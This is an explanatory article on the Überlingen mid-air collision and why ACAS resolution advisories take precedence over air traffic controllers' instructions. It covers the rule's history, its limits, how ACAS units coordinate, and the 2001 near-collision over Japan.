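# Why collision-avoidance advisories take precedence over air traffic controllers, and where that rule stops

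## The Überlingen collision and the two systems that keep aircraft apart

Air traffic controllers on the ground keep airliners apart by radio. Large airliners also carry an airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which detects nearby aircraft and warns the crew of a coming collision. On most flights, controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that ACAS issues no warnings. But the two systems run independently, and occasionally a controller orders a descent just as ACAS issues an instruction to climb. This happened on 1 July 2002 above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, and two aircraft collided. The main account of the accident is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the BFU, Germany's federal bureau of aircraft accident investigation.

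### How controllers keep aircraft apart

A controller is responsible for a block of airspace and follows the aircraft in it on a radar screen. The main duty is separation, which means keeping a minimum distance between any two aircraft. At the Zurich control centre in 2002, airliners at cruising height had to stay 1,000 feet apart vertically or, with the radar system working normally, 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. These distances are much larger than aircraft need to miss each other, so that a controller or pilot who makes a mistake still has time to correct it.

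Controllers keep aircraft separated by issuing clearances, which authorise a crew to fly a given route, level or manoeuvre. A crew that wants to climb asks for a higher level, and the controller grants it if no other traffic is in the way. Levels are given in hundreds of feet, so flight level 360 is roughly 36,000 feet. If two routes cross at the same level, a good controller moves one of the aircraft minutes ahead, using an ordinary descent of about 1,000 feet a minute.

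### How ACAS works

SKYbrary's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* (2025), an article in an online reference work on aviation safety, defines ACAS as a system that operates independently of ground-based equipment. ACAS relies on transponders, the radio devices that aircraft use to answer radar signals. As the BFU describes the process, an ACAS unit interrogates the transponders of surrounding aircraft, which reply. The unit calculates the other aircraft's distance from the delay of the reply, finds its bearing with a directional antenna, and reads its altitude from the reply itself. It uses successive replies to extrapolate both flight paths to the closest point of approach, the moment when the two aircraft will be nearest to each other, and recalculates the time left until then every second.

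If the time left falls below a first threshold and the predicted vertical distance is too small, the crew hears "traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory, or TA, warns the pilots to be ready because another aircraft may become a threat, but it does not call for a manoeuvre.

At a second threshold, the system issues a resolution advisory, or RA, which is an order to climb, descend, level off or keep a vertical speed. An RA usually comes 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach, with more warning at high altitude. Above flight level 200, the thresholds on the aircraft at Überlingen were 48 seconds for a TA and 35 seconds for an RA.

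Every RA has an upward or downward sense, and ACAS never orders a turn. An ordinary "climb" RA requires a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, and ACAS is designed on the assumption that the pilot begins the manoeuvre within five seconds. On both aircraft at Überlingen the pilot had to fly the manoeuvre by hand, since ACAS gave only a spoken command and a display of the vertical speeds to fly and to avoid. If the first climb is not separating the aircraft enough, ACAS issues a stronger "increase climb" RA, which requires 2,500 feet a minute. If both aircraft carry ACAS, the two units exchange messages so that their RAs have opposite senses.

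An RA is meant to make aircraft miss each other, by a much smaller margin than a controller would plan. It is for cases where separation has already broken down or is about to, which is why the BFU calls ACAS the "last line of defence".

Both aircraft at Überlingen carried TCAS II, the older of the two kinds of ACAS now accepted on large aeroplanes in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires ACAS on turbine-powered aeroplanes that have a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kg or are authorised to carry more than 19 passengers. Until March 2025 it accepted only version 7.1 of the TCAS II logic. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then admitted ACAS Xa as an alternative, following a change to the international standards. Unmanned aircraft fall outside the requirement. No other member of the ACAS X family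 had approval for European airspace when the air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL published the current edition of its *ACAS Guide* (2025).

### How two aircraft came to be at the same level

The Boeing 757 was flying cargo north from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. The Tupolev Tu-154 was flying west on a charter from Moscow to Barcelona, with 60 passengers and a crew of nine. Times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

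At 21:26:36 the Zurich controller cleared the Boeing to climb to flight level 360, and it reached that level at 21:29:50. At 21:30:11 the Tupolev's crew called Zurich for the first time and reported the same level. The aircraft were about 64 nautical miles apart and converging at right angles. The controller had both on radar, and one routine instruction would have resolved the conflict if he had noticed it. The Tupolev's flight strip already showed a descent to flight level 350 further along its route.

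He did not notice, because he was doing several people's work with some of his equipment unavailable. His colleague had gone to rest at about 21:15, a night-shift custom that management tolerated. Technicians were altering the centre's systems, so the radar was running in a fallback mode without the visual alert that would have drawn his attention to the two aircraft. He was also guiding a late Airbus towards Friedrichshafen from the next workstation, on another frequency. The technicians had switched off the main telephone lines and the backup was defective, so he spent part of these minutes on seven failed attempts to ring Friedrichshafen. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict after their own system alerted them at 21:33:24, and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich without getting through. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written under contract to EUROCONTROL,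 criticised the BFU for saying little about the risk assessment that should precede such technical work.

The BFU calculated that the controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to preserve 1,000 feet of separation at a normal rate of descent. He gave the order at 21:34:49, one minute too late.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict before the controller did. From about 21:33 they had been discussing an aircraft that their ACAS display showed approaching from the left, then about 27 nautical miles away. At 21:34:36 the pilot flying said that he had it in sight, and two seconds later he said that the display showed zero, meaning no difference in altitude. The crew therefore knew that an aircraft was converging at their own level. They had not heard it on the radio, because the Boeing had made no transmissions since before they joined the frequency.

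At 21:34:30 the Boeing's copilot, who had been flying, handed over to the captain and left his seat to go to the lavatory. The BFU infers from this that neither pilot had yet seen the Tupolev on the display.

### The last fifty seconds

At 21:34:42 both ACAS units issued a TA. The aircraft were 10 nautical miles apart.

At 21:34:49 the controller, who had now seen the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend to flight level 350 and to expedite, because he had crossing traffic. The transmission took just under eight seconds. His radar showed him the positions and levels of both aircraft, but he could not know that ACAS had alerted both crews, because the automatic link that could have sent an RA to the ground was not in use. In the Tupolev, an instructor in the right-hand seat was in command and handling the radio, and he told the pilot flying to descend before the controller had finished speaking.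 After the TA, the crew were expecting to have to avoid something, and the order fitted that expectation.

At 21:34:56, as the controller's transmission ended, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the control column forward and both ACAS units issued an RA. The units had no access to what controllers and pilots were saying, so the order to descend did not affect their calculation. Their data showed two aircraft in level flight, about 35 seconds from meeting, with the Boeing some 50 feet lower. Because the logic avoids sending one aircraft through the other's level, the Boeing received "descend, descend" and the Tupolev "climb, climb".

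The Boeing's captain followed his RA. Within two seconds he had disconnected the autopilot and started down, and about twelve seconds later the aircraft was descending at the required 1,500 feet a minute. The controller had just told the Tupolev to descend, and the captain could have heard this because he was on the same frequency. But no one had given the Boeing an instruction that conflicted with its RA.

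The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting orders. A third pilot, who had no duties on this flight and sat behind the others, pointed out that the RA was to climb. The instructor answered that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the third pilot asked. At 21:35:02 the pilot flying pulled the column back, which stopped the descent from steepening. This may have been a late response to the RA. The BFU thinks it more likely that he was smoothing out a descent he had begun too sharply. The recorded data fit that reading, since the aircraft kept descending.

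The controller had received no reply to his first order, so at 21:35:03 he repeated it more urgently. This cut the argument short. The instructor acknowledged at once, the pilot pushed the column forward again, and the rate of descent passed 2,000 feet a minute.

The controller added that there was traffic at the Tupolev's two o'clock position, at flight level 360. The Boeing was actually to the left, at ten o'clock, and the instructor searched the sky to the right in vain. The Boeing had also left flight level 360, but the controller could not have seen this because his radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show its descent until 21:35:24. The wrong level was the more damaging error for the Tupolev's crew, because descending made sense if the other aircraft was staying at 360. One man in the cockpit, the navigator, read the situation correctly and called out, while the controller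 was still talking, that the other aircraft was going to pass beneath them.

The controller saw on his screen that the Tupolev had begun to descend. He assumed the problem was solved and turned to the Airbus, whose crew had just called. At 21:35:10 the Boeing's crew received an "increase descent" advisory and complied. At 21:35:19, 23 seconds after their initial RA, they reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich. The BFU judged that this was the first moment the frequency was free. The Airbus was calling on the other frequency at the same time, and he did not hear the report. The BFU doubts that hearing it would have saved the aircraft, since the controller would have had only a few seconds to work out a new instruction and get it obeyed.

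At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's unit issued "increase climb". Only the third pilot remarked on it, with the words "It says climb!"

The Tupolev's ACAS computer survived, and its memory held data on both aircraft. The recorded vertical speeds lag slightly behind the real movements because the unit calculated them from successive altitude readings, but they show both aircraft descending at the same time.

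| Time (UTC) | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Tu-154 vertical speed (ft/min) | Boeing 757 vertical speed (ft/min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:56 | 7.11 | −155 | 0 |
| 21:35:04 | 5.48 | −1,072 | −377 |
| 21:35:10 | 4.30 | −1,871 | −1,462 |
| 21:35:18 | 2.73 | −2,347 | −2,640 |
| 21:35:25 | 1.40 | −1,920 | −2,370 |
| 21:35:31 | 0.24 | −1,841 | −2,392 |

Each unit thus had data showing that the other aircraft was also descending. The version of TCAS II aboard could reverse the direction of an RA, but only under conditions meant to keep it from switching back and forth. One condition was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft stayed too close in height to meet it, so TCAS did not reverse either RA.

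In the final seconds, both crews recognised the danger by eye. The Boeing's captain pushed his control column fully forward and the Tupolev's pilot pulled his back. At 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet, the Boeing's tail fin struck the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage. The Tupolev broke up in the air. The Boeing, with most of its fin gone, crashed into a forest about 7 km away. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

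### Two sufficient orders

Either of the orders given to the Tupolev would probably have prevented the collision by itself. EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter and found that the first RAs would have kept the aircraft a safe vertical distance apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The controller's instruction came too late to preserve separation, but the BFU concluded that it too would have averted the collision if ACAS had not reacted. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the other crew followed ACAS.

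The pilots' manuals explain part of the difference. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against an RA. The Tupolev's manual described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and ACAS as an additional instrument. But elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to an advisory. The Tupolev's crew had never practised RAs in a simulator and, according to their operator, had never received a real one.

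They could not have settled the matter from the international rules either. The ACAS operating procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots to use their "best judgement" in resolving a conflict and did not cover an RA that contradicted a controller. The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes of the accident.

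When a controller's instruction contradicts an ACAS resolution advisory (RA), the pilot must follow the RA. On 1 October 2002, three months after the collision, the BFU urged ICAO to require this.

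## What the rule requires of pilots and controllers

ICAO wrote the rule into its procedures in 2003. It now stands in the ACAS chapter of PANS-OPS, ICAO's procedures for aircraft operations, which EUROCONTROL reproduces as it read on 1 December 2024. The European Union has made the same duties law as SERA.11014, part of its Standardised European Rules of the Air, and the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* has the same wording for Britain. When an RA occurs, pilots must:

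1. respond immediately by following it, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft;
2. follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre;
3. never manoeuvre in the opposite sense.

The exception in the first duty mainly concerns stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings, which outrank ACAS.

To follow an RA, the pilot normally disconnects the autopilot and flies the vertical speed shown on the instruments. This takes only a small change in pitch. According to European guidance quoted by EUROCONTROL, going from level flight to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute requires a pitch change, in degrees, of about 1,000 divided by the true airspeed in knots, which is 4 degrees at 250 knots and 2 degrees at 500. The pilot should make the change over about five seconds, which produces an acceleration of roughly a quarter of gravity. If ACAS then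 strengthens or reverses the RA, the pilot must begin responding within two and a half seconds, half the time allowed for the first RA, and manoeuvre more sharply. On many newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the RA while the pilot monitors it. Those crews must follow the same rule, including the duty to report.

### Following, not responding and opposing

The rule distinguishes between a crew that carries on as before despite an RA and one that manoeuvres against it. The duty to respond has an exception for the safety of the aircraft, but the ban on manoeuvring against the RA has no exception. Being unable to fly a "climb" RA therefore does not permit a crew to descend.

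Pilots may be unable to follow a resolution advisory (RA) to climb when they are near the aircraft's maximum altitude, where little power is left for climbing. EUROCONTROL warns them not to assume this, because they can trade airspeed for height. Even if they cannot comply, they must never manoeuvre opposite to the RA.

Manoeuvring against an RA is dangerous because the other aircraft may be manoeuvring too. If both carry ACAS, the other crew have an RA in the opposite sense. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, and the first has a "climb" RA while the second follows a "descend" RA at 1,500 feet a minute. Ignoring the time taken to start the manoeuvre, the second aircraft will be 500 feet lower after 20 seconds. If the first has climbed at the same rate, they are 1,000 feet apart. If it has stayed level, they are 500 feet apart, which is less than ACAS planned but still a miss.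 If it has descended at the same rate, they are still at the same height.

ICAO drew this distinction in its 1997 training objectives, which it reissued with a letter to member states, *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002). A pilot who decides not to follow an RA must not change vertical speed in the opposite direction. However, maintaining the current vertical speed is a middle course between following the RA and opposing it only if the aircraft is in level flight. An aircraft that is already descending when it receives a "climb" RA keeps descending if the pilot does nothing. A note in PANS-OPS warns that a "lack of manoeuvres" can also leave an aircraft moving against the sense of its RA and lead to a collision.

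SERA.11014 also requires crews to fly with ACAS in a mode that produces RAs, so they cannot avoid the duty by switching RAs off. The exceptions are when the operator's approved list allows the equipment to be out of service, and when abnormal procedures or limits on the aircraft's performance call for TA-only mode, in which ACAS gives traffic advisories but no RAs.

### When precedence begins and ends

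After a TA, the pilot must keep following the controller's instructions, including any assigned heading or rate of climb, unless ACAS issues an RA. ACAS often issues a TA when the controller has kept the aircraft properly separated, and a pilot who manoeuvres on a TA alone may create the conflict it warned of. *ACAS Bulletin 19* (Drozdowski, 2016) lists a case in which a crew made this mistake by stopping their descent because of a TA.

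An RA takes precedence as soon as it is issued. The crew do not need to tell the controller before they respond, and the rule applies even if the controller has kept the aircraft properly separated. In Europe, according to EUROCONTROL, the required separation still exists when over two thirds of RAs are issued. The order of the instructions does not matter either. According to Flight International's summary, the BFU wanted pilots to obey the RA regardless of what a controller told them before, during or after it, until they were clear of the conflict.

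Überlingen shows how abruptly a pilot's duty can change. The Tupolev's crew had received only a TA when the controller began telling them to descend, so under today's rule they would have had to obey him. Seven seconds later ACAS issued a climb advisory, and they would then have had to abandon the descent they were just beginning, even though the controller's instruction had not changed.

Precedence normally ends when ACAS announces "clear of conflict". The crew must then return promptly to their last clearance, or ask the controller for another. Before that, ACAS may weaken the RA, for example by changing "climb" to "level off" once the aircraft are far enough apart. The crew must follow the weaker RA as promptly as the first, which brings them back towards their clearance sooner. Occasionally an RA disappears without a "clear of conflict" announcement, and the danger may not be over. In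 that case, EUROCONTROL advises crews to keep watching the traffic and ask the controller for advice.

### Vertical movement only

An RA tells the pilot only how fast to climb or descend, so it overrides only the vertical part of a clearance. Under PANS-OPS and SERA.11014, the crew must not deviate from their path more than the RA requires. The controller may have placed a third aircraft 1,000 feet above or below, and a pilot who climbs or descends faster than the RA requires may cause a conflict with it. If the crew respond correctly, most RAs that require a departure from the clearance should take the aircraft no more than a few hundred feet from it.

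The crew must still obey any part of the clearance that is compatible with the RA. In an example from ICAO's ACAS manual, a controller has told an aircraft to turn onto the localizer, the radio beam that guides it towards the runway. The aircraft can often make that turn while following an RA to climb. Similarly, in its 1997 training objectives, ICAO told pilots to level off at their assigned altitude if they could do so while complying with an RA to reduce their climb or descent.

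A pilot cannot always continue a cleared turn while flying an RA. A banked aircraft climbs less well, so if the turn makes the required vertical speed difficult to reach, the pilot should level the wings and fly the RA. EUROCONTROL tells pilots to do this even though stopping the turn may bring the aircraft closer together horizontally. ACAS will then change the RA if necessary.

Pilots may not start a turn on their own initiative based on the ACAS traffic display. The direction it shows for another aircraft can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, and the display does not show what that aircraft's crew or the controller intends to do.

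### What the controller must do

PANS-ATM, the ICAO procedures for air traffic management, requires controllers to give aircraft the same service whether or not they have ACAS, and forbids controllers to count on ACAS when they plan how to keep aircraft apart.

When a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path. The controller acknowledges with "Roger" and issues no new level or heading until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". Even an instruction that agrees with the RA could distract the crew when their workload is very high, and ACAS might reverse the RA before they carry out the instruction.

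The controller stops being responsible for separating the aircraft from any others that its manoeuvre directly affects as soon as the aircraft departs from its clearance to comply with an RA, or its pilot reports one. This can happen before the controller knows about the RA. The crew must therefore report it as soon as their workload permits, because the controller might otherwise issue an instruction on the assumption that he is still in charge of the encounter. Some countries also display RAs to controllers automatically, but pilots there must still report them.

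Responsibility returns to the controller when the controller acknowledges the crew's report that they have resumed their clearance, not at the words "clear of conflict". If the crew are still returning to that clearance, the controller can instead issue a new one and becomes responsible again once they acknowledge it.

The standard phrases mark these stages. The pilot puts the aircraft's callsign first, and uses "TCAS" whichever kind of ACAS is aboard.

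| Occasion | Pilot's phrase | Controller's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The crew begin to depart from their clearance to follow an RA | "TCAS RA" | "Roger" |
| The controller gives an instruction that contradicts the RA | "Unable, TCAS RA" | "Roger" |
| The RA is over and the crew are returning to their clearance | "Clear of conflict, returning to" and the clearance | "Roger" or a new instruction |
| The RA is over and the crew are back on their clearance | "Clear of conflict", the clearance and "resumed" | "Roger" or a new instruction |

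When reporting an RA, pilots do not say whether it is to climb or descend, because that may change during the encounter. They need not report an RA they can follow without leaving their clearance, and they should not report TAs at all. Imprecise wording matters because a report changes what the controller may do. Drozdowski describes a pilot's report that left a controller confused about the controller's responsibilities.

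Controllers may still give information to a crew who are following an RA, and EUROCONTROL recommends that they describe the surrounding traffic if the crew ask. But the UK government's *Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems and Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems* tells British military controllers not to give such information routinely. It allows them to do so when safety makes it essential, for example when a nearby aircraft is not transmitting its altitude. The Überlingen collision offers some support for this caution, because the controller told the Tupolev's crew during their RA that the other aircraft was to the right when it was to the left.

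The hardest case for a controller is seeing two aircraft dangerously close when neither crew has reported an RA. The crews may have no RA and depend on the controller, or they may have one they have not had time to report, which an order to climb or descend could contradict. EUROCONTROL therefore recommends horizontal instructions, which cannot contradict an RA and may help keep the aircraft apart. However, a pilot already busy with an RA may be unable to turn as well, and will give the RA priority. At Überlingen, the Zurich controller ordered a descent. A turn would at least not have contradicted the RA that the Tupolev's crew received as he finished speaking.

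### What the pilot in command still decides

The pilot in command remains legally responsible for the aircraft during an RA. Nothing in ICAO's rules of the air (Annex 2) relieves the pilot of responsibility for taking the action that will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on RAs. This provision was in paragraph 3.2.2 at the time of the collision and now opens section 3.2. Under PANS-OPS, which goes further, the duties imposed on pilots in command do not prevent them from exercising "their best judgement and full authority" in choosing how to resolve a conflict.

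Read literally, this clause undoes the rule that pilots must follow the RA, because it leaves them free to judge otherwise. ICAO could have removed the clause when it amended its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* in 2003, but instead extended it, adding "or avert a potential collision" to the existing wording about resolving a traffic conflict. The clause has a lower rank in European law, where it appears only in the guidance that accompanies SERA.11014.

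A narrower reading fits the rest of ICAO's material better. ICAO would have had no reason to add a specific duty to follow an RA against a controller's instruction if pilots could set the RA aside whenever they judged best. The training objectives of 1997 also require the airline to specify in advance when a crew need not follow an RA, which "should not be an item left to the discretion of a crew". On this reading, the clause protects a pilot who meets a danger not anticipated in the procedure, but does not allow him to follow the controller's instruction merely because it seems more sensible.

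The pilot must follow an RA, but he still has to recognise it, fly it accurately and notice if following it would endanger the aircraft. If he departs from it, he must answer for the result. A 2001 American advisory circular, quoted by the BFU, states that a crew that does not respond to an RA "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation".

### How the rule came about

In its training objectives of August 1997, five years before Überlingen, ICAO had already considered the case of a pilot who receives an RA and a conflicting instruction from a controller, and concluded that "the pilot should follow the RA". European regulators repeated this in a leaflet for airlines the following year. But these were aims for training courses and did not change the operating procedures in PANS-OPS.

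National authorities filled the gap in different ways. The BFU found that Germany's published procedures in 2000 allowed a pilot to disregard an RA if he could see the other aircraft and judged that he did not need to deviate. The American circular made a similar exception. The manufacturer of the TCAS units aboard both aircraft at Überlingen told pilots to follow an RA that was inconsistent with their clearance, unless they invoked emergency authority. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), already in preparation when the aircraft collided, urged all crews to follow RAs and described five incidents in which inadequate responses had reduced safety.

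An earlier near-collision between two wide-bodied airliners, over Japan on 31 January 2001, prompted ICAO to act. Passengers and crew were injured. As at Überlingen, a controller's instruction conflicted with an RA and a crew manoeuvred against the RA. The Japanese investigators published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, and recommended that ICAO strengthen its rules. On 30 August, ICAO wrote to its member states asking them to make sure that airlines' manuals and training stressed the importance of following RAs, even against a controller's instructions.

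The BFU made its own recommendation a month later, just before ICAO's Air Navigation Commission began to review the matter. The BFU's recommendation may have added urgency, but ICAO had already put the Japanese recommendations on the agenda. In its account of the changes, *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), ICAO credited the Japanese investigation.

The ICAO Council approved the new PANS-OPS duties for use in 2003. It also adopted an amendment to Annex 6 requiring airlines, from 27 November that year, to include ACAS procedures and training in their operations manuals. Law (2003), who managed EUROCONTROL's ACAS programme, wrote that the amended procedures made the duty to follow RAs clear. According to Flight International, the BFU had also asked for the duty to be added to Annex 2. ICAO did not change that annex's sentence about the pilot's responsibility.

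ICAO has kept the 2003 wording of the three central duties but revised the procedures around them. The 2003 text still asked pilots to report which direction they were deviating, as the Boeing's crew had done with the words "TCAS descent". ICAO introduced a new phrase for reporting RAs on 22 November 2007, according to *Changes to ICAO Rules Regarding TCAS RAs* (Drozdowski, 2007). That month, *When ATC meets TCAS II* (Law, 2007) gave an example of the rule working properly. A controller mistakenly cleared an Airbus A320 to climb from flight level 320 to 340, across the path of a Boeing 737 at 330. A crew received an RA that conflicted with the controller's instruction and correctly followed the RA.

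## Why both aircraft must obey the same source

When two aircraft carry ACAS, their units choose RAs as a pair, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The coordination argument for following an RA against a controller starts from this pairing:

1. If two aircraft are about to meet at the same height, whether they miss depends on what both crews do. A climb is safe only if the other aircraft does not climb as well.
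2. The crews have no time to agree between themselves who will climb.
3. Their ACAS units have already given them opposite RAs.
4. The other crew will probably follow theirs.
5. A crew that manoeuvres against its own RA will therefore probably move the same way as the other aircraft.

The equipment ensures that the RAs are opposite. Whether the other crew follow theirs depends on their training and on the rule itself.

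### How two units arrive at opposite RAs

ACAS units communicate through Mode S, a type of transponder that can send a message to one particular aircraft. When a unit selects an RA against another aircraft with ACAS, it sends that aircraft a restriction, which EUROCONTROL describes as a negative command such as "do not pass above". This command leaves the other unit only downward RAs to choose from. Each unit checks for such a message before it selects an RA. If it has received one, it chooses an RA in the opposite vertical direction to the other aircraft's. If not, it chooses the direction that best fits the positions and movements of the two aircraft.

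Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, so it chooses freely between up and down, and the other takes the opposite direction. Occasionally both detect the threat at the same moment, before either has received the other's message, and they may choose the same direction. The unit whose transponder has the higher Mode S address, a 24-bit identifying number, then reverses its RA, which it can do on the next cycle, about a second later. The unit with the lower address may not reverse to resolve the conflict, because the two RAs would clash again if both changed. The address only determines which unit gives way and doesn't indicate which aircraft is better placed to climb.

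Both units repeat their messages at least once a second for as long as the RA lasts. The receiving unit records the restriction but does not reply, and each unit sets the strength of its own RA independently. If several aircraft are in conflict, the units coordinate two at a time.

EUROCONTROL warns that the word "coordination" may mislead, because the exchange between the units is "merely a straightforward announcement of intent", not a negotiation. The message carries the sense of the RA, upward or downward, but the pilot may be flying the other way.

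Ladkin (2004), in *Causal Analysis of the ACAS/TCAS Sociotechnical System*, counts the crews as parts of the collision avoidance system, because the equipment can only display and announce a resolution advisory (RA), and a pilot has to move the aircraft. At Überlingen, he argues, the equipment worked as designed but the system as a whole did not, because one crew acted contrary to the design.

### What each crew's choice does to the gap

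Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach, when the first receives a "climb" RA and the second a "descend" RA. Each pilot takes five seconds to react, then accelerates vertically at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute.

That speed is 25 feet a second. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so the pilot needs about 3.1 seconds to reach it, during which the aircraft moves about 39 feet vertically. Nearly 17 seconds remain, enough for another 420 feet or so. Each aircraft that manoeuvres therefore moves about 460 feet vertically.

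If a crew manoeuvres against its RA just as promptly, and neither unit changes its RA, the vertical gap at the closest point is as follows.

| | Second crew descend, following their RA | Second crew stay level | Second crew climb, against their RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crew climb, following their RA | 920 ft | 460 ft | 0 ft |
| First crew stay level | 460 ft | 0 ft | 460 ft |
| First crew descend, against their RA | 0 ft | 460 ft | 920 ft |

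If both crews climb, both descend or both stay level, they leave no vertical gap between the aircraft. The first crew's safest choice is therefore to do whatever the second crew are least likely to do. If crews everywhere follow their resolution advisories (RAs), the second crew are least likely to oppose theirs by climbing, so the first crew should climb. Each crew's reason to follow its RA grows stronger as other crews comply more reliably.

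The table also shows a gap of 920 feet if both crews oppose their RAs. In this symmetrical case, neither direction is better, and the aircraft only need to go different ways.

A longer warning produces a larger gap. Each aircraft moves about 210 feet with a warning of 15 seconds and about 710 feet with a warning of 35 seconds. The second crew's response always doubles the gap, but it matters most when the warning is short, because altimeter errors could cancel much of the separation one aircraft achieves alone. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter*, published in the first years after Europe made ACAS compulsory in January 2000, reported a 25-fold reduction in collision risk if both aircraft have ACAS and both pilots follow their RAs.

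### Why disobeying can be worse than having no ACAS

A crew that ignores an RA loses the protection of its own ACAS. According to the training objectives ICAO reissued in 2002, the crew also makes the other aircraft's ACAS less effective than it would be if the crew's aircraft had no ACAS.

An aircraft that manoeuvres against its resolution advisory (RA) can be more dangerous than one without ACAS, because its unit has already sent a restriction that limits which RAs the other aircraft's unit can issue. Suppose the first aircraft has no ACAS and has begun to descend. The second aircraft's unit detects the descent and can order a climb, which leaves a gap of 920 feet. Now suppose the first aircraft has ACAS and its unit has selected a climb. The restriction limits the second unit to downward RAs. If the first crew make the same descent anyway, the second crew follow their RA down with them,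 and the gap is zero.

The contrast is weaker if the first aircraft starts to descend only after the second unit has chosen its RA. Even without a restriction, the second unit might have chosen "descend" and would then have to change its RA, but it could do so without first dealing with a contrary message from the other aircraft.

TA-only mode, which produces no RAs, avoids this particular harm. Other ACAS units treat an aircraft in that mode as if it had a transponder but no ACAS, so they remain free to choose the direction of their own RAs. A crew with RAs switched on has in effect committed to a direction, and breaking that commitment is worse than never having made it.

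### The near-collision over Japan in 2001

Seventeen months before Überlingen, another crew made the same choice as the Tupolev crew, although it was daylight and they could see the other aircraft. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2002) of Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission gives the sequence of events second by second.

On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people aboard was climbing from Tokyo towards flight level 390. A DC-10 of the same airline, carrying 250 people, was cruising at flight level 370 towards Tokyo's other airport. A trainee controller was handling both aircraft under a supervisor. The trainee and the supervisor had forgotten the DC-10 when a conflict alert appeared on the radar screen at 15:54:15 local time. Within four seconds, each crew had a traffic advisory (TA).

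The trainee mistook one aircraft for the other and at 15:54:27 began telling the 747 to descend to flight level 350. The 747's captain disengaged the autopilot and reduced thrust. At 15:54:34 the DC-10 received a "descend" RA, and a second later the 747 received a "climb" RA. The 747's crew were then reading back the controller's instruction, and the ground recorder picked up the words "climb, climb, climb" along with their reply.

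The 747's nose rose briefly, then dropped again. By 15:54:43 both aircraft were losing height. The 747's captain later explained that the descent had already begun and that pulling up with so little thrust risked a stall. The captain had also assumed that the controller understood the whole traffic situation, and the DC-10 had appeared to be flying level.

If the DC-10 had stayed level, the 747's descent beneath it would have worked. But the DC-10's crew were following their own RA. The 747's "climb" RA was a clue to this, because a unit that issues a climb RA restricts the other aircraft to downward RAs. The 747's traffic display did not show the DC-10 descending until 15:54:54, eleven seconds after the descent began.

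From 15:54:51 until they passed each other about 20 seconds later, the two aircraft's recorded altitudes stayed within about 200 feet of each other. The DC-10's unit had strengthened its RA to "increase descent", but this added little separation because the 747 was also descending quickly. The trainee twice told the DC-10 to turn but got no reply. The supervisor then took over and ordered Japan Airlines 957 to descend, but no such flight was in the area. At 15:55:02 the supervisor told the 747 to climb, which matched its RA, but the 747 kept descending.

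The crews avoided a collision by manoeuvring visually. At about 15:55:05 the DC-10's pilots moved their controls from nose-down to nose-up, although their RA still called for a descent, while the 747's captain pushed the nose down further. The aircraft passed each other at about 15:55:11, with a vertical gap that the 747's captain estimated at 10 metres. The violent manoeuvre injured 100 people aboard the 747, nine of them seriously. The SKYbrary article *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* credits the 747's crew with preventing the collision, but according to the recorded data, the DC-10's crew also helped by slowing their descent.

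Both crews had ended up manoeuvring against their RAs, a combination that produces a gap in the table. This is not a model to follow, because each crew was reacting in the last few seconds to the aircraft it could see, and neither could have known beforehand that the other would also abandon its RA.

### Whether a rational crew could oppose an RA

Ladkin argues that an ideally rational commander in the Tupolev could have decided to descend. He bases this on what followed from everything the crew had been told, which he calls their "rational cognitive state", rather than on what they actually thought.

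The controller had wrongly reported traffic at two o'clock, while the crew could see the Boeing's lights to their left and find it on their display. A commander who believed both the controller and the display would conclude that there were two other aircraft, the one he could see and another somewhere to the right that was missing from the display. Since the controller had ordered a descent to avoid the unseen aircraft, it was presumably at the Tupolev's level or above. The commander would then descend, against the RA, because climbing might mean hitting the aircraft he could not see, while descending took him towards one he might avoid by eye.

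This reasoning could explain why a crew would continue descending, but not why the Tupolev began to descend, because the controller mentioned two o'clock only after the descent had started. Ladkin does not claim that the crew reasoned this way.

He also claims that descending was the only decision consistent with all the procedures that applied to the crew, once their exceptions are taken into account. That claim goes too far, because his own list includes ICAO guidance that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an RA, and the BFU found the same prohibition in the Tupolev's manual.

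The decision problem is still real, and it shows why crews need a common rule. The Tupolev's commander might have had a good reason to descend, but the Boeing's crew could not have allowed for it, because they had no reason to think there was a third aircraft. On Ladkin's analysis, the two crews and the controller each had a different picture of the encounter. If every crew follows its RA instead of its own best reasoning, each needs to know only that the others will do the same, and does not have to guess what they have been told.

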